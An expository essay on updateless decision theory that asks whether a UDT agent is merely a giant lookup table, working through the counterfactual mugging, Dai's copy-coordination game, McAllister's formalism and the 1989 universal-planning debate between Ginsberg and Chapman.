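# Is an updateless decision procedure just a giant lookup table? One algorithm and its rival interpretations

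## Background: why an updateless agent pays after losing the toss

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice that Wei Dai proposed in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. A UDT agent acts on the policy that looked best before it observed anything, where a policy is a complete mapping from every observation the agent might make to an action. On the usual account of rational choice, by contrast, an agent revises its beliefs after observing its situation and then picks the best available act. Since a policy pairs inputs with outputs, anyone can write it down as a table, and readers have argued since 2010 about what follows from that. If an agent's best policy does not depend on anything it observes, does the agent decide anything when it acts, or does it only look up an action that was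 already set?

### The counterfactual mugging

The theory is easiest to understand through a puzzle that came a few months before it. In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Vladimir Nesov (2009) describes Omega, a being who can predict what people would do and who never lies. Omega tosses a fair coin. On tails, Omega asks you for $100. On heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid the $100 on tails. You learn all this after the coin has come up tails, and you must decide whether to pay.

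Nesov set up the problem to rule out the easy reasons for paying. You will never meet Omega again, so a reputation for paying is useless. You learn about the game and the result at the same time, so you had no chance to sign a contract with a third party beforehand. Such a contract could have made you lose $1,000 for refusing Omega, which would make paying the cheaper option. Some readers believe that every outcome of a random event happens in some parallel branch of the universe, so Nesov also specified a deterministic coin that lands the same way in practically all branches. This means there aren't many copies of you receiving $10,000 in other branches.

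The argument for paying uses expected utility, which an agent computes for each option by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the products. The standard rule, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, is to take an option that no other option beats on expected utility. (Below, a dollar counts as one unit of utility.) Which option the rule selects depends on the probabilities used. An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it holds before it observes anything, and its posterior is the set it holds afterwards. Getting from prior to posterior is called updating, and AlephNeil's (2010) introduction, *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, gives the usual method: the agent multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by how likely that possibility made the observation, then rescales the results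 so that they add up to one.

In Nesov's case the prior gives heads and tails 0.5 each. Hearing "the coin landed tails" from an honest Omega has probability zero if the coin landed heads and one if it landed tails, so the posterior gives heads 0 and tails 1. By the prior, the policy of paying is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950,

and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. By the posterior, the heads term drops out.

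| | Worth by the prior | Worth after seeing tails |
|---|---|---|
| Pay on tails | $4,950 | −$100 |
| Refuse on tails | $0 | $0 |

An updating agent conditions its probabilities on what it observes and then picks the act with the highest expected utility. It uses the right-hand column and keeps its money. An updateless agent uses the left-hand column and pays. It also sees the coin, and hands over the $100 only when the coin shows tails, but it doesn't change the weights in its calculation based on what it sees.

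Paying is favored across a wide range of odds. With these sums, it has the higher expected value under the prior as long as the probability of heads is above 1 in 101. Omega can also be an imperfect predictor. If the coin is fair and Omega is equally accurate about payers and refusers, paying still has the higher expected value as long as that accuracy is above 50.5%.

Readers of Nesov's post disagreed about whether any of this is a reason to pay. One tried to make the left-hand column intuitive by supposing that the coin had come up heads and Omega had told you that you would have been $10,000 richer, except that a simulation showed you refusing to pay. You would then wish you were the sort of person who pays, and being that sort of person means paying when the coin comes up tails. Another reader replied that the coin has already come up tails, so paying $100 now does nothing to the chance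 of getting $10,000. Both have their arithmetic right, but they disagree about which column an agent should use.

### Which prior?

The left-hand column relies on probabilities of 0.5, and *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, a LessWrong post of July 2009, asked where they come from. Someone who has only heard about the case assigns 0.5 to each side of the coin, but someone whom Omega has told the result does not. An updateless agent has to keep using the first person's probabilities even after Omega tells it the result, so its prior has to be written into it, or otherwise settled, without using that observation.

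Whether an updateless agent should pay can depend on its prior. A commenter under Nesov's post invented No-mega, who asks for nothing and gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose No-mega emerges from a box with probability *p*, and otherwise Omega emerges and tosses the coin as before. The policy of paying Omega is now worth (1 − *p*) × $4,950 and the policy of refusing is worth *p* × $10,000, so paying is better only if *p* is below about 33%. (The commenter who first worked this out got 9/29, or 31%, by setting the loss at a tenth of the prize, where Nesov has a hundredth.) This is no objection to UDT, since UDT doesn't imply that paying is best under every prior. But the claim that an updateless agent pays holds only if the agent's prior gives Omega's game enough weight against games that favor refusing.

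### Dai's proposal

Dai published his post in August 2009, before the name "updateless" was in use. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the same forum, had been discussing a "timeless decision theory" that he had not yet published. Dai did not expect to see it soon, so he tried to assemble an alternative from existing ideas.

Dai modeled the agent as a program S, which receives an input X containing all its memories and sensory data and returns an output Y. The world is a larger program that runs S somewhere inside it. If S returns Y on input X, then every part of the world that runs S on X will get Y, and so will every part that runs another program S′ that always gives the same answers as S. Omega need not run the agent itself, as long as the answer it computes depends on the agent's answer in the way a good prediction would. Estimating these dependencies is a hard problem for the agent, which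 Dai set aside by assuming a "mathematical intuition", a component that assigns probabilities to the ways the world might run given what the agent returns.

Dai then wrote the mugging as a few lines of code, with Omega asking on heads instead of tails, which changes nothing. The agent starts with $100. An agent that pays ends with either $0 or $10,100, an average of $5,050, while one that refuses ends with $100 either way, so the gap is again $4,950. The agent may ignore a possible world when nothing in that world depends on its present answer. The world where Omega would have paid out does depend on that answer, so the agent keeps it in the sum and never sets its probability to zero and rescales.

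Despite its name, an updateless agent can respond to evidence, as another of Dai's examples shows. An urn holds five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball is red, and it earns a score that rewards accurate probabilities. The policy with the best average score, judged before the first draw, is to state the number of red balls left divided by the total number left, which is 5/10 at the start, 4/9 after one red ball, and 3/8 after two. An updating agent would give the same numbers, but the updateless agent reaches them without revising a belief, because its policy assigns different answers to different histories.

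### Policies as tables

Here are the two policies from the mugging, written out in full. The policy of paying is:

| Observation | Action |
|---|---|
| Heads | Accept whatever Omega gives |
| Tails | Hand over $100 |

And the policy of refusing:

| Observation | Action |
|---|---|
| Heads | Accept whatever Omega gives |
| Tails | Keep the $100 |

A machine that stored one of these tables could play Omega's game without calculating anything. It would find the row for what it had observed and take the action listed there. A stored list that pairs each input with an output in this way is called a lookup table. A giant lookup table (often GLUT) has a row for every input an agent could ever receive, and for any agent with reasonably rich senses it would be far too large to build.

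The two tables differ only in the tails row, but that row determines how much money the agent receives on heads. This dependence distinguishes the mugging from everyday decisions. AlephNeil described cases like the mugging as games that contain "telepathic robots", mechanical players that can see the agent's strategy for a situation whether or not it ever comes up.

A little notation makes the point exact. Write *P(w)* for the prior probability of a possible world *w*, and *U(w, π)* for the utility that results there if the agent follows policy *π*. An updateless agent picks the policy that maximises

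*V(π)* = Σ *P(w)* × *U(w, π)*,

where the sum runs over all the worlds in the prior. Now suppose that what happens in each world depends only on the row of the table for what the agent observes in that world. Then the sum falls apart into separate pieces, one for each observation, and the agent can fill in each row without looking at the others. Updating would give the same result, because conditioning on an observation just drops the worlds that do not contain it and multiplies the rest by a common factor, and a common factor cannot change which act comes out on top. The urn works this way. The mugging does not, because the utility on heads depends on the row for tails. An agent that discards the heads world before filling in the tails row has thrown away most of what that row is worth.

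(Dai's original version, UDT1, picks the best output for the input at hand, and his later UDT1.1 picks the best whole policy and then applies it. Both pay Omega.)

### Functions and algorithms

Whether an updateless agent *is* its table depends on the difference between a function and an algorithm. A function is just a pairing of inputs with outputs. An algorithm is a procedure that computes a function, and many algorithms can compute the same function.

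One child works out 7 + 5 by starting at seven and counting on five. Another recalls the answer from a memorised table of the hundred single-digit sums. Both answer correctly for every pair of digits, so they compute the same function on single digits, but they use different algorithms. Nobody could tell which child was which from a list of their answers to these sums. But if they were asked for 12 + 7, the first child could still count on, while the second would have no entry to recall.

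A rule can be much smaller than a lookup table that makes the same predictions. In Dai's urn example, the rule for the best prediction is a single division, while the table needs 671 rows, one for each sequence of colours the agent could have seen before a draw.

Dai's setup already relies on the distinction, since S and S′ are different programs that compute the same function. In *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (2011), a short formal write-up, Tyrrell McAllister also defined a policy as a function from inputs to outputs. He noted in passing that an agent that has found the best policy and remembers it need not calculate expected utilities again. Such an agent did a lot of computation to find the policy, but afterwards it behaves much like the child with the memorised sums.

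### Where the dispute arose

Philosophers had already raised a version of this worry about commitment. Wolfgang Schwarz, who has blogged about Newcomb's Problem, another puzzle with a predictor, observed that if you bind yourself in advance to a choice there, you turn your future self into an automaton. Instead of deciding from its own information and goals, that later self would "simply execute your plan". The agent in Nesov's case has had no chance to bind itself, but an updateless agent acts as though it had. Philosophers dispute whether an agent's need for binding counts against its decision rule. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne argued in 2004 that a rule is not at fault if it leads agents to disaster only when they cannot bind themselves. Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, argued for rejecting that defence.

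The dispute over lookup tables and interpretations began on LessWrong in June 2010, when McAllister published *UDT agents as deontologists*. McAllister asked what an agent could be thinking as it hands Omega the $100. He suggested picturing it as a deontologist, who cares whether an act is right and not about its consequences, instead of as an agent that cares about every possible world. One commenter took this to mean an agent that consults an internal list of which decisions to take. Another objected that such a list would turn UDT into a giant lookup table, when McAllister had only offered a new interpretation of the same algorithm. An interpretation here is an account of what an agent believes, cares about or acts for that leaves its algorithm unchanged. Other commenters doubted that the new interpretation told them anything about UDT in particular. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision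 theory as commitment*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers another interpretation, which treats the same recommendations as something like cooperation with one's past self.

Participants in that thread sometimes conflated two questions. The first is whether an updateless agent is just its table, meaning that a complete list of its inputs and outputs captures everything that matters about how it decides. The second is whether describing the agent's concerns differently changes anything if its algorithm and every row of its table stay the same.

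## The case that an updateless agent is a lookup table

An observer could record what any deterministic agent would do on every input. In that sense even a thermostat is a lookup table, so this alone is no objection to UDT. A critic has a stronger argument against UDT1.1, the later of Dai's two versions, because the agent itself uses a table to decide. It compares complete tables, picks the best one without using its observation, and then follows the row for that observation.

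### The two formulas

McAllister wrote out both versions in the same notation:

- *X* is the agent's input and *Y* is an output it could return, as in Dai's setup.
- *E* is a history, a full description of how all the worlds the agent considers might run.
- *U(E)* is the utility of that history.
- *M* is the mathematical intuition. *M(X, Y, E)* is the probability that the worlds would run as *E* describes if the agent returned *Y* on input *X*. For any given *X* and *Y*, these probabilities add up to one.

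When UDT1 receives *X*, it calculates for each possible output

*EU(Y)* = Σ *M(X, Y, E)* × *U(E)*,

where the sum runs over all histories, and it returns the *Y* with the highest total.

UDT1.1 scores mappings instead of single outputs. A mapping *f* is a policy, which gives an output *f(X)* for every input *X*, and *M(f, E)* is the probability that the worlds would run as *E* describes if the agent followed *f*. Before it uses any input, the agent calculates

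*EU(f)* = Σ *M(f, E)* × *U(E)*

for every mapping it might follow. Call the mapping with the highest total *g*. On input *X*, the agent returns *g(X)*. (The formula for *V(π)* given earlier is a special case, in which *M* is certain how each world would run under each policy, and *U* adds up the utilities of the separate worlds, weighted by their prior probabilities.)

The second calculation does not use the input *X*. *M*, *U* and the set of mappings are parts of the agent from the start, so the agent would choose the same mapping before the coin toss as after it. A builder would want this. *UDT agents as deontologists* points out that a builder who will receive the utility the agent earns has to write in the probabilities known when the agent is built.

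In Dai's description, the agent receives its input, puts it aside, finds *g*, and then goes back to the input. McAllister's version finds *g* first, but the order makes no difference to the output.

The critic can build on McAllister's remark that once an agent remembers *g*, it has no more expected utilities to calculate. Suppose a builder does the whole calculation beforehand and makes a machine that contains only *g*. The machine has no probabilities, no utilities and no model of Omega, yet it gives the same output as the full UDT1.1 agent on every input. If the full agent found *g* yesterday and remembers it, today both just look up a row of *g*. It is hard to identify anything the full agent does when it pays that the machine doesn't do.

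A builder could also work out an updating agent's answers in advance. But an updating agent, as its theory describes it, uses the observation to change the probabilities in its calculation, while a UDT1.1 agent uses it only to find the right row. UDT1 is between the two. It never revises its prior, but *X* appears in its formula, so it has to calculate again for each new input unless someone has stored the answers.

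*Towards a New Decision Theory* already included whole tables, before Dai had a separate version of the theory for them. For the urn of red and white balls, Dai suggested a cruder method than deduction, in which the agent generates many random functions from past draws to predictions and computes the average score of each. This would probably find a function close to the best one.

A commenter under the same post used a giant lookup table to define the correct output. Suppose the agent's creator had enough time and computing power to write a table with the best output for every input the agent might meet. The commenter proposed that on input *X*, the agent should work out and return the entry for *X*. Such an agent pays Omega, because paying had the higher expected utility for its creator at the time of writing the agent. The commenter was unsure how this rule related to the updateless algorithm,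 and another participant joked that it amounted to passing the buck. The rule is still close to the critic's picture, since the agent's task is to give the answer that someone else would have written down beforehand.

### One table for two copies

Dai moved to UDT1.1 because of a game, described in February 2010, that an agent seems unable to win by choosing one row at a time. Omega copies you and gives each copy a different number, 1 or 2. Each copy sees its own number and chooses A or B, and the two can't communicate. If they choose differently, each gets $10. If they choose the same, neither gets anything. Both copies care about the total, so there are four policies to compare:

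| Policy | Output on 1 | Output on 2 | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | A | A | 0 |
| AB | A | B | 20 |
| BA | B | A | 20 |
| BB | B | B | 0 |

UDT1.1 finds that AB and BA tie for first place. It needs a tie-breaking rule, and any fixed one works, such as choosing the policy that comes first alphabetically. Both copies run the same calculation with the same rule, so both choose AB. The copy that sees 1 reads off A, the copy that sees 2 reads off B, and together they earn 20.

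UDT1 starts from the input instead. The copy that sees 1 has to estimate what the other copy would do if it returned A, and what the other would do if it returned B. Dai tried both answers that seemed available:

- Suppose that returning A on 1 implies that the other copy returns A on 2. By symmetry, returning B implies that the other returns B. The copies then match whatever they do, and they earn nothing.
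- Suppose that returning A on 1 implies that the other copy returns B on 2. By symmetry, returning B implies that the other returns A. Both outputs now seem to earn 20, so the copy is indifferent and might as well return A. But the copy that sees 2 reasons in the same way and also returns A, so again they earn nothing.

In the second case, the tie-break that helps UDT1.1 hurts UDT1. UDT1.1 uses it to choose between whole policies, which can treat the two numbers differently, while UDT1 uses the same rule to choose between outputs, separately for each number.

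Nesov thought Dai was wrong to assume symmetry. The copy really returns only one of the two outputs, so the probabilities it attaches to "if I return A" and "if I return B" need not be symmetric. Dai answered that something in the algorithm would have to treat the two cases differently, and he could find nothing in UDT1 that did. Neither had a worked-out account of the mathematical intuition, so the safe conclusion is that UDT1 may fail here and that UDT1.1 succeeds without settling the question.

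UDT1 can also run into trouble for reasons other than symmetry. Suppose an experimenter tells each of two players which of two buttons to press, and the instructions may differ. If both obey, each wins $500. If only one obeys, each wins $100, and if neither does, they win nothing. Obeying is better whatever the other player does. But imagine a version of UDT1 that acts only on what it can prove, and looks for statements of the form "if every copy of me that sees this instruction obeys it, the utility is U". It has no easy way to prove one, because the utility also depends on what a player with the other instruction does. A version of UDT1.1 that works by proof can evaluate the policy "obey whatever the instruction is", which covers both players and gives a definite result.

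Some readers found Dai's copying game too easy to be interesting, since anyone can see that one copy should take A and the other B. Dai replied that the challenge was to design an algorithm that would solve this problem and every other problem it might face, and to see whether it could do so just by reasoning about how its copies' outputs depend on each other.

The game strengthens the critic's case in one respect, because it shows that agents who have to coordinate may have no reason for their choices beyond the table itself. For the copy that sees 1, A is no better than B until something settles the row for 2. The best reason it can give for choosing A is that the table both copies use lists A for 1, and an arbitrary rule picked that table over its mirror image. In the mugging, by contrast, a UDT1.1 agent can justify its tails row by the $10,000 that row earns on heads.

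Dai claimed the repair works when all the agents have the same source code and preferences. Dai also described a harder game for two agents that are identical except in their preferences. If they choose differently, one gets 4 and the other 5, depending on who chooses what. If they choose the same option, both get 0. The agents rank the policies differently, and Dai could see no principled way for them to pick between the two good outcomes.

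### Strategies as complete plans

Game theorists were comparing tables long before UDT. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern defined a strategy as a complete plan that specifies what a player will choose in every possible situation, given the information the player would have there. They added that starting with such a plan doesn't limit the player's freedom, because each choice in it can depend on everything the player would know at that point. A poker player could give a complete plan to a stand-in who understood nothing about poker, and the stand-in would make the same choices the player would have made.

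Teams are the closest parallel to Dai's copies. *15-888 Computational Game Solving* (2021), a set of lecture notes, gives the example of players who collude at a poker table. The team does best if its members coordinate their moves instead of playing independent strategies. Dai's two copies are also a team whose members see different things, and AB is the team's plan, with one row for each copy.

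Nesov objected that a mapping from inputs to outputs is too simple to be a strategy, because a single mapping can't represent an exchange in which an agent acts, sees how its environment responds, and acts again. But an input in UDT includes the agent's whole memory, so a table can have one row for the opening move and another for each way the exchange might go after it. McAllister was content to treat the set of mappings as a large collection of giant lookup tables, and asked why that wouldn't be enough for Dai's purposes.

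This parallel weakens the charge against UDT. If having a complete plan made someone a lookup table, then every player in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory would be one. The critic can reply that the plan is usually the theorist's device, since few poker players have ever had a complete plan and the theory doesn't require them to think of one before they bet. UDT1.1, by contrast, is an agent that chooses a plan and then follows it. The two cases do differ in how the agent reaches its decision, but the table is the same kind of object in both.

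### A table inside the mathematical intuition

So far the table has been *g*, the mapping that UDT1.1 calculates. A more damaging possibility is that someone has hidden a table in *M*, so that the calculation only returns what they put in.

McAllister showed how this could happen while trying to defend UDT1 by finding a mathematical intuition that would let it win Dai's game. With the intuition below, UDT1 wins. The third column gives the history to which *M* assigns probability one, with the output on input 1 written first.

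| Input | Output considered | Predicted history | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | AB | 20 |
| 1 | B | BB | 0 |
| 2 | A | AA | 0 |
| 2 | B | AB | 20 |

The copy that sees 1 is certain that the other copy will return B whatever happens, so it returns A. The copy that sees 2 is certain that the other will return A, so it returns B. They earn 20, and each has followed the UDT1 formula exactly.

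Nesov called this "cheating" because McAllister had chosen the winning strategies first and then relabeled them as mathematical intuition. The third column does contain the policy AB, since *M* predicts B for one copy and A for the other. McAllister replied that the example was only meant to prove that a UDT1 agent could win, and that Dai hadn't explained where the mathematical intuition comes from either. Nesov answered that the same method could prove too much, since adjusting *M* can make an agent take any available action, including the worst.

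The copies get the worst result in this game if each is certain that the other will return B. Both then return A, expecting 20, and earn nothing. The formula still picks the output with the highest expected utility, but the expectations are wrong.

Someone could rig UDT1.1 too, though not in this game. Here a policy determines the outputs of both copies and therefore the whole history, so there is no freedom in choosing an *M* consistent with this. The mugging leaves some freedom, because the agent's policy affects the heads world only through Omega's prediction, and *M* has to estimate how strongly the prediction depends on the policy. If *M* treats the two as unrelated, UDT1.1 keeps its $100. The theory's best-known recommendation therefore depends on *M*, which its formulas leave almost entirely unspecified.

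Nesov was criticizing McAllister's example, not arguing that UDT agents are lookup tables. But the objection provides a stronger argument for that claim than McAllister's remark about memory does. An agent that remembers *g* had to find it first, whereas the builder of an agent with a rigged *M* chose the answer before the agent calculated it.

McAllister tried to rule out rigging with conditions that don't mention which policy wins. In outline, there were three:

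- **Certainty.** For each input and output, *M* gives probability one to a single history.
- **Accuracy.** If the agent expects a certain utility from the output it chooses, it really gets that utility.
- **Counterfactual accuracy.** Suppose someone reached into the program and changed the output on one input while leaving the other output alone. The history that resulted would have to be the one that *M* predicted for the changed output.

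In Dai's game, *M* also has to predict histories that contain the output under consideration. That leaves two possible histories for each of the four combinations of input and output, so 16 candidates for *M* satisfy the certainty condition. McAllister worked through the cases and found that every candidate that met the other two conditions won the game. There are two such candidates, one leading to AB and the other to BA. The intuition that makes both copies return A fails on accuracy, because each copy expects 20 and gets nothing.

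These conditions don't guarantee a good policy in other games. Suppose each copy gets $100 if both choose A, $200 if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. An intuition that assigns probability 1 to the other copy choosing A makes both choose A, and it meets all three conditions. Each copy predicts the other correctly and would lose money by switching alone. Together they earn $200, while UDT1.1, which compares whole policies, would choose B for both and earn $400. McAllister's conditions require only that each output be the best reply to the other, not that the pair be the best available. McAllister wasn't optimistic that the conditions would extend to games in general, and suspected that in some games they might exclude every winning UDT1 agent.

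Nesov's main objection to the approach was that a designer isn't supposed to fill in the values of *M* for a particular game. The mathematical intuition should be a general algorithm that takes descriptions of the worlds and a proposed decision and estimates what would follow. The designer picks the algorithm, which then produces the probabilities and might produce better ones with more computing power. In Dai's game, Nesov didn't see how the algorithm could be certain of anything, since nothing in the problem lets the agent infer which of the two winning policies its copies will follow. A slightly higher probability for one policy might still be enough to decide the matter.

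If *M* has to be general in this way, a builder can no longer insert a table for one game without affecting the agent's answers in all the others. But this requirement only describes the kind of *M* a designer needs, not how to build it. Dai had simply assumed a mathematical intuition, and McAllister's formalism doesn't specify how much of the worlds' source code *M* can examine. The formulas alone therefore don't show whether the agent worked out its policy or its builder inserted it.

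The lookup-table argument is right about everything an agent does once it has its policy, because retrieval is then enough. But it doesn't cover how the agent came to have that policy, which can take much more work. With 20 possible inputs and two possible outputs, a table has only 20 rows, but a search that tried every policy would have to compare 1,048,576 tables. Dai's original post began by ruling out a similar shortcut. An agent deciding what to output can't settle the question with "run S", because it is trying to work out what S should be. Likewise, it can't look up its output before the table has been chosen.

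## The case that the table only specifies the agent

The critic reads UDT1.1's formula as instructions to score every mapping, keep the best one, and look up the row for the agent's input. In an exchange with McAllister, Nesov instead called the "algorithm" descriptive, "a definition of optimality of a decision", and denied that it specifies how an agent should compute that decision. On this reading, an agent satisfies UDT if it returns the output that the best policy lists for its input, and its builder can choose any method that produces that output.

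Sorting works the same way. A list of numbers is in ascending order if no number comes before a smaller one. Someone could sort a list by writing out every ordering and checking each against this definition, which for 20 different numbers means up to 2.4 × 10^18 orderings. Merge sort, a standard method that sorts small pieces and then combines them, gets the same result in fewer than 70 comparisons. So the definition doesn't imply that a computer has to go through all the orderings.

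### What "denotational" means

Another LessWrong comment, probably also Nesov's, calls not-updating "the same kind of simplified denotational behemoth as a GLUT". The word "denotational" comes from computer science, where Christopher Strachey and Dana Scott worked on denotational semantics in the early 1970s. Future of Coding's *The Misunderstood Roots of FRP Can Save Programming* describes denotational semantics as a way of modeling programming languages with mathematical objects. The expression "7 + 5" denotes the number twelve, and a program can denote the function it computes. Merge sort and the search through every ordering denote the same function, so a purely denotational description leaves out the difference in how long they take. A giant lookup table is such a description written out in full, with every output but no method for computing it.

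The commenter defends UDT but also considers an agent that never updates too big to build. Such an agent has to keep its whole prior, and a prior written out world by world gets large very quickly. For 20 yes-or-no facts, it needs 1,048,575 separate probabilities. Probabilistic graphical models reduce this by recording which facts depend directly on which others. If each fact depends directly on at most two others, 80 numbers are enough. The commenter thought a usable decision theory would need some similarly compact structure, and would have to "update what it can" or else keep several partly dependent states of knowledge together. The commenter therefore treats not updating as part of the agent's description, and leaves open the possibility that a working agent might do some updating.

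### Counting rows and policies

Suppose an agent has |X| possible inputs and |Y| possible outputs. A lookup table for this agent has |X| rows. Each row can contain any of the |Y| outputs, whatever the other rows contain, so there are |Y|^|X| possible lookup tables. The table below gives both counts for an agent with two actions.

| Yes-or-no observations | Rows in one table | Policies to compare |
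|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 5 | 32 | 4,294,967,296 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 1.8 × 10^308 |

With ten observations, the finished table fits into 128 bytes, because each row needs only one bit to record which of the two actions to take. But a computer that scored a billion billion policies per second would take more than 10^282 years to compare every possible one.

The critic's machine contains only *g*, the best mapping. Storing *g* would be easy here, but no builder could find it by following the formula literally. The builder would need a shorter method, which an agent could also use, one input at a time or all at once.

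McAllister raised a problem that more computing power wouldn't solve. An input includes the agent's whole memory, and the agent can't assume a limit on how long that memory will get. The agent may therefore have infinitely many possible inputs and infinitely many mappings to score, in which case there may be no mapping with the highest expected utility.

An agent with only two actions can still have no best policy. Suppose a button pays 100 − 100/*n* dollars if the agent first presses it on day *n*. The agent lives forever and always knows what day it is. Pressing first on day 2 earns $50, on day 10 $90, and on day 100 $99. Any policy that eventually presses the button earns less than one that waits another day, and a policy of never pressing it earns nothing.

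Nesov first answered that any infinite object in a problem comes with a finite description, so the agent only has to turn that into a finite description of a solution. McAllister accepted this for infinitely long histories, since the formula passes those to the mathematical intuition and the utility function without explaining how either works. But the formula includes the step of choosing the best mapping, and a finite description of the set of mappings doesn't show how to find the best one. McAllister added that the sum over histories, which UDT1 also uses, may not be well defined if there are infinitely many histories.

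Nesov then called the algorithm a definition of optimality. Nesov didn't mind if there was no maximum, because the agent's computing resources would limit how good a policy it could find, as they would in a contest to define the largest number. Agents could sometimes remove the infinities, and almost always find a finite approximation that improved with more resources and ingenuity. McAllister accepted the answer, but thought the description would be better if it specified when these methods work.

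Nesov's reply needs a small correction. When no policy is best, a definition of optimality doesn't pick out any decision. Expected utility still ranks pressing the button on day 100 above pressing it on day 10, and an agent can use that ranking to keep improving its policy. But the ranking doesn't determine when the agent should stop improving its policy and press the button.

### When an agent can fill in one row at a time

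In many finite problems, an agent can find its best action without comparing policies. Suppose it makes one observation in each world, and that the utility in a world depends only on the action its policy lists for that observation. For each observation *x* and action *a*, define a row score

*R(x, a)* = Σ *P(w)* × *U(w, a)*,

where the sum runs only over the worlds in which the agent observes *x*. Every world belongs to exactly one of these groups, so the value of a whole policy is

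*V(π)* = Σ *R(x, π(x))*,

with one term for each observation. The action in a given row appears in only one term, so the agent gets the highest total by choosing the action with the highest score in each row.

Updating gives the same answer. An updating agent's expected utility for action *a* is *R(x, a)* / *P(x)*, where *P(x)*, the prior probability of observing *x*, is the same for every action. (If *P(x)* is zero, the agent can't divide by it, but then the row adds nothing to the policy's value and any action will do.)

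Take an agent that hears a weather forecast and decides whether to carry an umbrella. Its prior gives 0.3 to a forecast of rain followed by rain, 0.1 to a forecast of rain followed by dry weather, 0.1 to a dry forecast followed by rain, and 0.5 to a dry forecast followed by dry weather. Carrying the umbrella is worth 5 in any weather. Leaving it at home is worth 8 if the day stays dry and 0 if it rains. The row scores are:

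| Forecast | Carry it | Leave it |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Dry | 3.0 | 4.0 |

The best policy is to carry the umbrella when the forecast is rain and leave it otherwise, which is worth 2.0 + 4.0 = 6.0. An updating agent that hears a forecast of rain divides the first row by 0.4 and gets 5 for carrying and 2 for leaving, so it also carries the umbrella.

With ten yes-or-no observations and two actions, this method needs 2,048 row scores instead of 10^308 policy values. An agent that has already made its observation needs only two row scores, one for each action.

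The counterfactual mugging violates the condition, because the utility on heads depends on the row for tails. If the agent groups worlds by what it observes in them, paying scores −$50 in the tails row and refusing scores $0, so the agent refuses.

The agent can still calculate one row without the others if it groups the worlds differently, as UDT1 does. The sum for a row should include every world whose utility depends on that row, whether or not the agent makes that row's observation in that world. Both worlds in the mugging depend only on the tails row, because on heads the agent only accepts what Omega gives. When Omega asks for the money, the agent needs just two sums, $4,950 for paying and zero for refusing. If its table has 1,023 other rows about unrelated matters, it can leave them all blank.

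So an agent that can't update may still not need a table. It can fill in each row separately as long as each world's utility depends on at most one row. For updating to give the same answers, that row must also be the one for what the agent observes in that world. The mugging violates only this second condition. Dai's game with two copies violates the first as well, because the copies earn $20 only if their rows differ.

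Even then, the agent only has to compare combinations of rows that affect each other. Dai's game has two such rows and four combinations. If an agent had 1,024 rows that interacted only in 512 separate pairs, it could find the best policy by scoring four combinations for each pair, or 2,048 in all.

These savings depend on knowing which worlds depend on which rows. In Nesov's story, Omega tells the agent this. In other problems, Dai left it to the mathematical intuition to work out.

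### The dispute over universal plans

Researchers in robot planning had a similar argument two decades before UDT. A classical planner works out a sequence of actions that leads from one known starting state to a goal. In *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments* (1987), Marcel Schoppers proposed giving the planner only the goal. The planner then couldn't commit to one course of events, so it had to specify reactions to the situations it anticipated. Schoppers called the result a universal plan. In one example, a robot stacked blocks while a baby wandered around and knocked them over.

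Matthew Ginsberg attacked the idea in *Universal Planning*, published in *AI Magazine* in 1989. He defined a universal plan as an arbitrary function from possible situations to primitive actions, meaning actions the agent can carry out immediately. "Think about your situation and decide what to do" is not a primitive action. Ginsberg's definition is very close to that of a policy. He assumed that some such function describes how the agent is meant to behave, and asked whether it was practical to give the agent the whole function explicitly, instead of a method for computing the entry it needs.

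Ginsberg argued that it wasn't practical by counting plans and circuits. An agent with *n* yes-or-no sensors can be in 2^*n* situations. Ginsberg supposed that the agent's plan is represented by a circuit of logic gates, each with two inputs and one output. Each gate can be one of only 16 types, and there is a limited number of ways to connect a given number of gates. There are therefore far fewer small circuits than plans, and most plans need on the order of 2^*n* gates. With ten sensors and one action that the agent either performs or doesn't, there are 2^1024 plans, the same number as in the ten-observation case above. Ginsberg's formula allows at most about 2^797 circuits with 50 gates, so fewer than one plan in 10^68 fits into a circuit of that size.

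One of Ginsberg's examples is stacking nine labeled blocks to spell "fruitcake", which involves more than 9!, or 362,880, possible situations. In another, a chess player sees a way to win the opponent's queen. The player can work out the details later if the opponent does something unexpected, but a universal plan has to include a response to every combination of moves. In a third, a baby keeps moving the same block. A person might carry two blocks at once or lock the baby in the bathroom, and the right choice could depend on whose baby it is and many other details.

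*Penguins Can Make Cake* (Chapman 1989), a reply in the same issue, argued that the count applies only to arbitrary functions. Chapman pointed out that the same reasoning would prove vision impossible, since an arbitrary function of an image needs a circuit whose size is exponential in the number of pixels. But vision isn't an arbitrary function, and a designer can use the regularities in a task to make the circuit much smaller. Ginsberg had noticed that the argument might also rule out planning, since a computer running a planner is also a collection of gates. His reason for thinking that planning was possible at all was that people seem to manage it by "figuring out what to do".

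Chapman wrote a program called Blockhead to show how much smaller an agent can be when it uses the structure of its problem. Blockhead copies a stack of labeled blocks. Chapman ran it on a problem with 45 blocks, and it acts correctly in all of the roughly 10^56 configurations. It keeps a few markers on the scene to track the block it is copying, the matching block it has to move, and the top of the new stack. If other blocks are on top of that matching block, it puts them on the table without checking what they are, so it never has to distinguish most of the configurations. A circuit of 152 gates chooses its actions.

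That number leaves out the visual system, which finds blocks by their labels and moves the markers. Chapman attributed the program's power to the interaction of the two parts, and acknowledged that the visual system read the blocks' positions directly from the simulation instead of working them out from an image. Ginsberg had already objected to a different blocks program because its designer gave it sensors that solved most of the problem. Still, neither part of Blockhead contains a row for each configuration.

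Chapman's other reply was that a program with memory can act differently on identical sensor readings, so it isn't a function from readings to actions. This doesn't help a defender of UDT, because UDT's inputs already include everything the agent remembers, and memory therefore only adds rows to the table.

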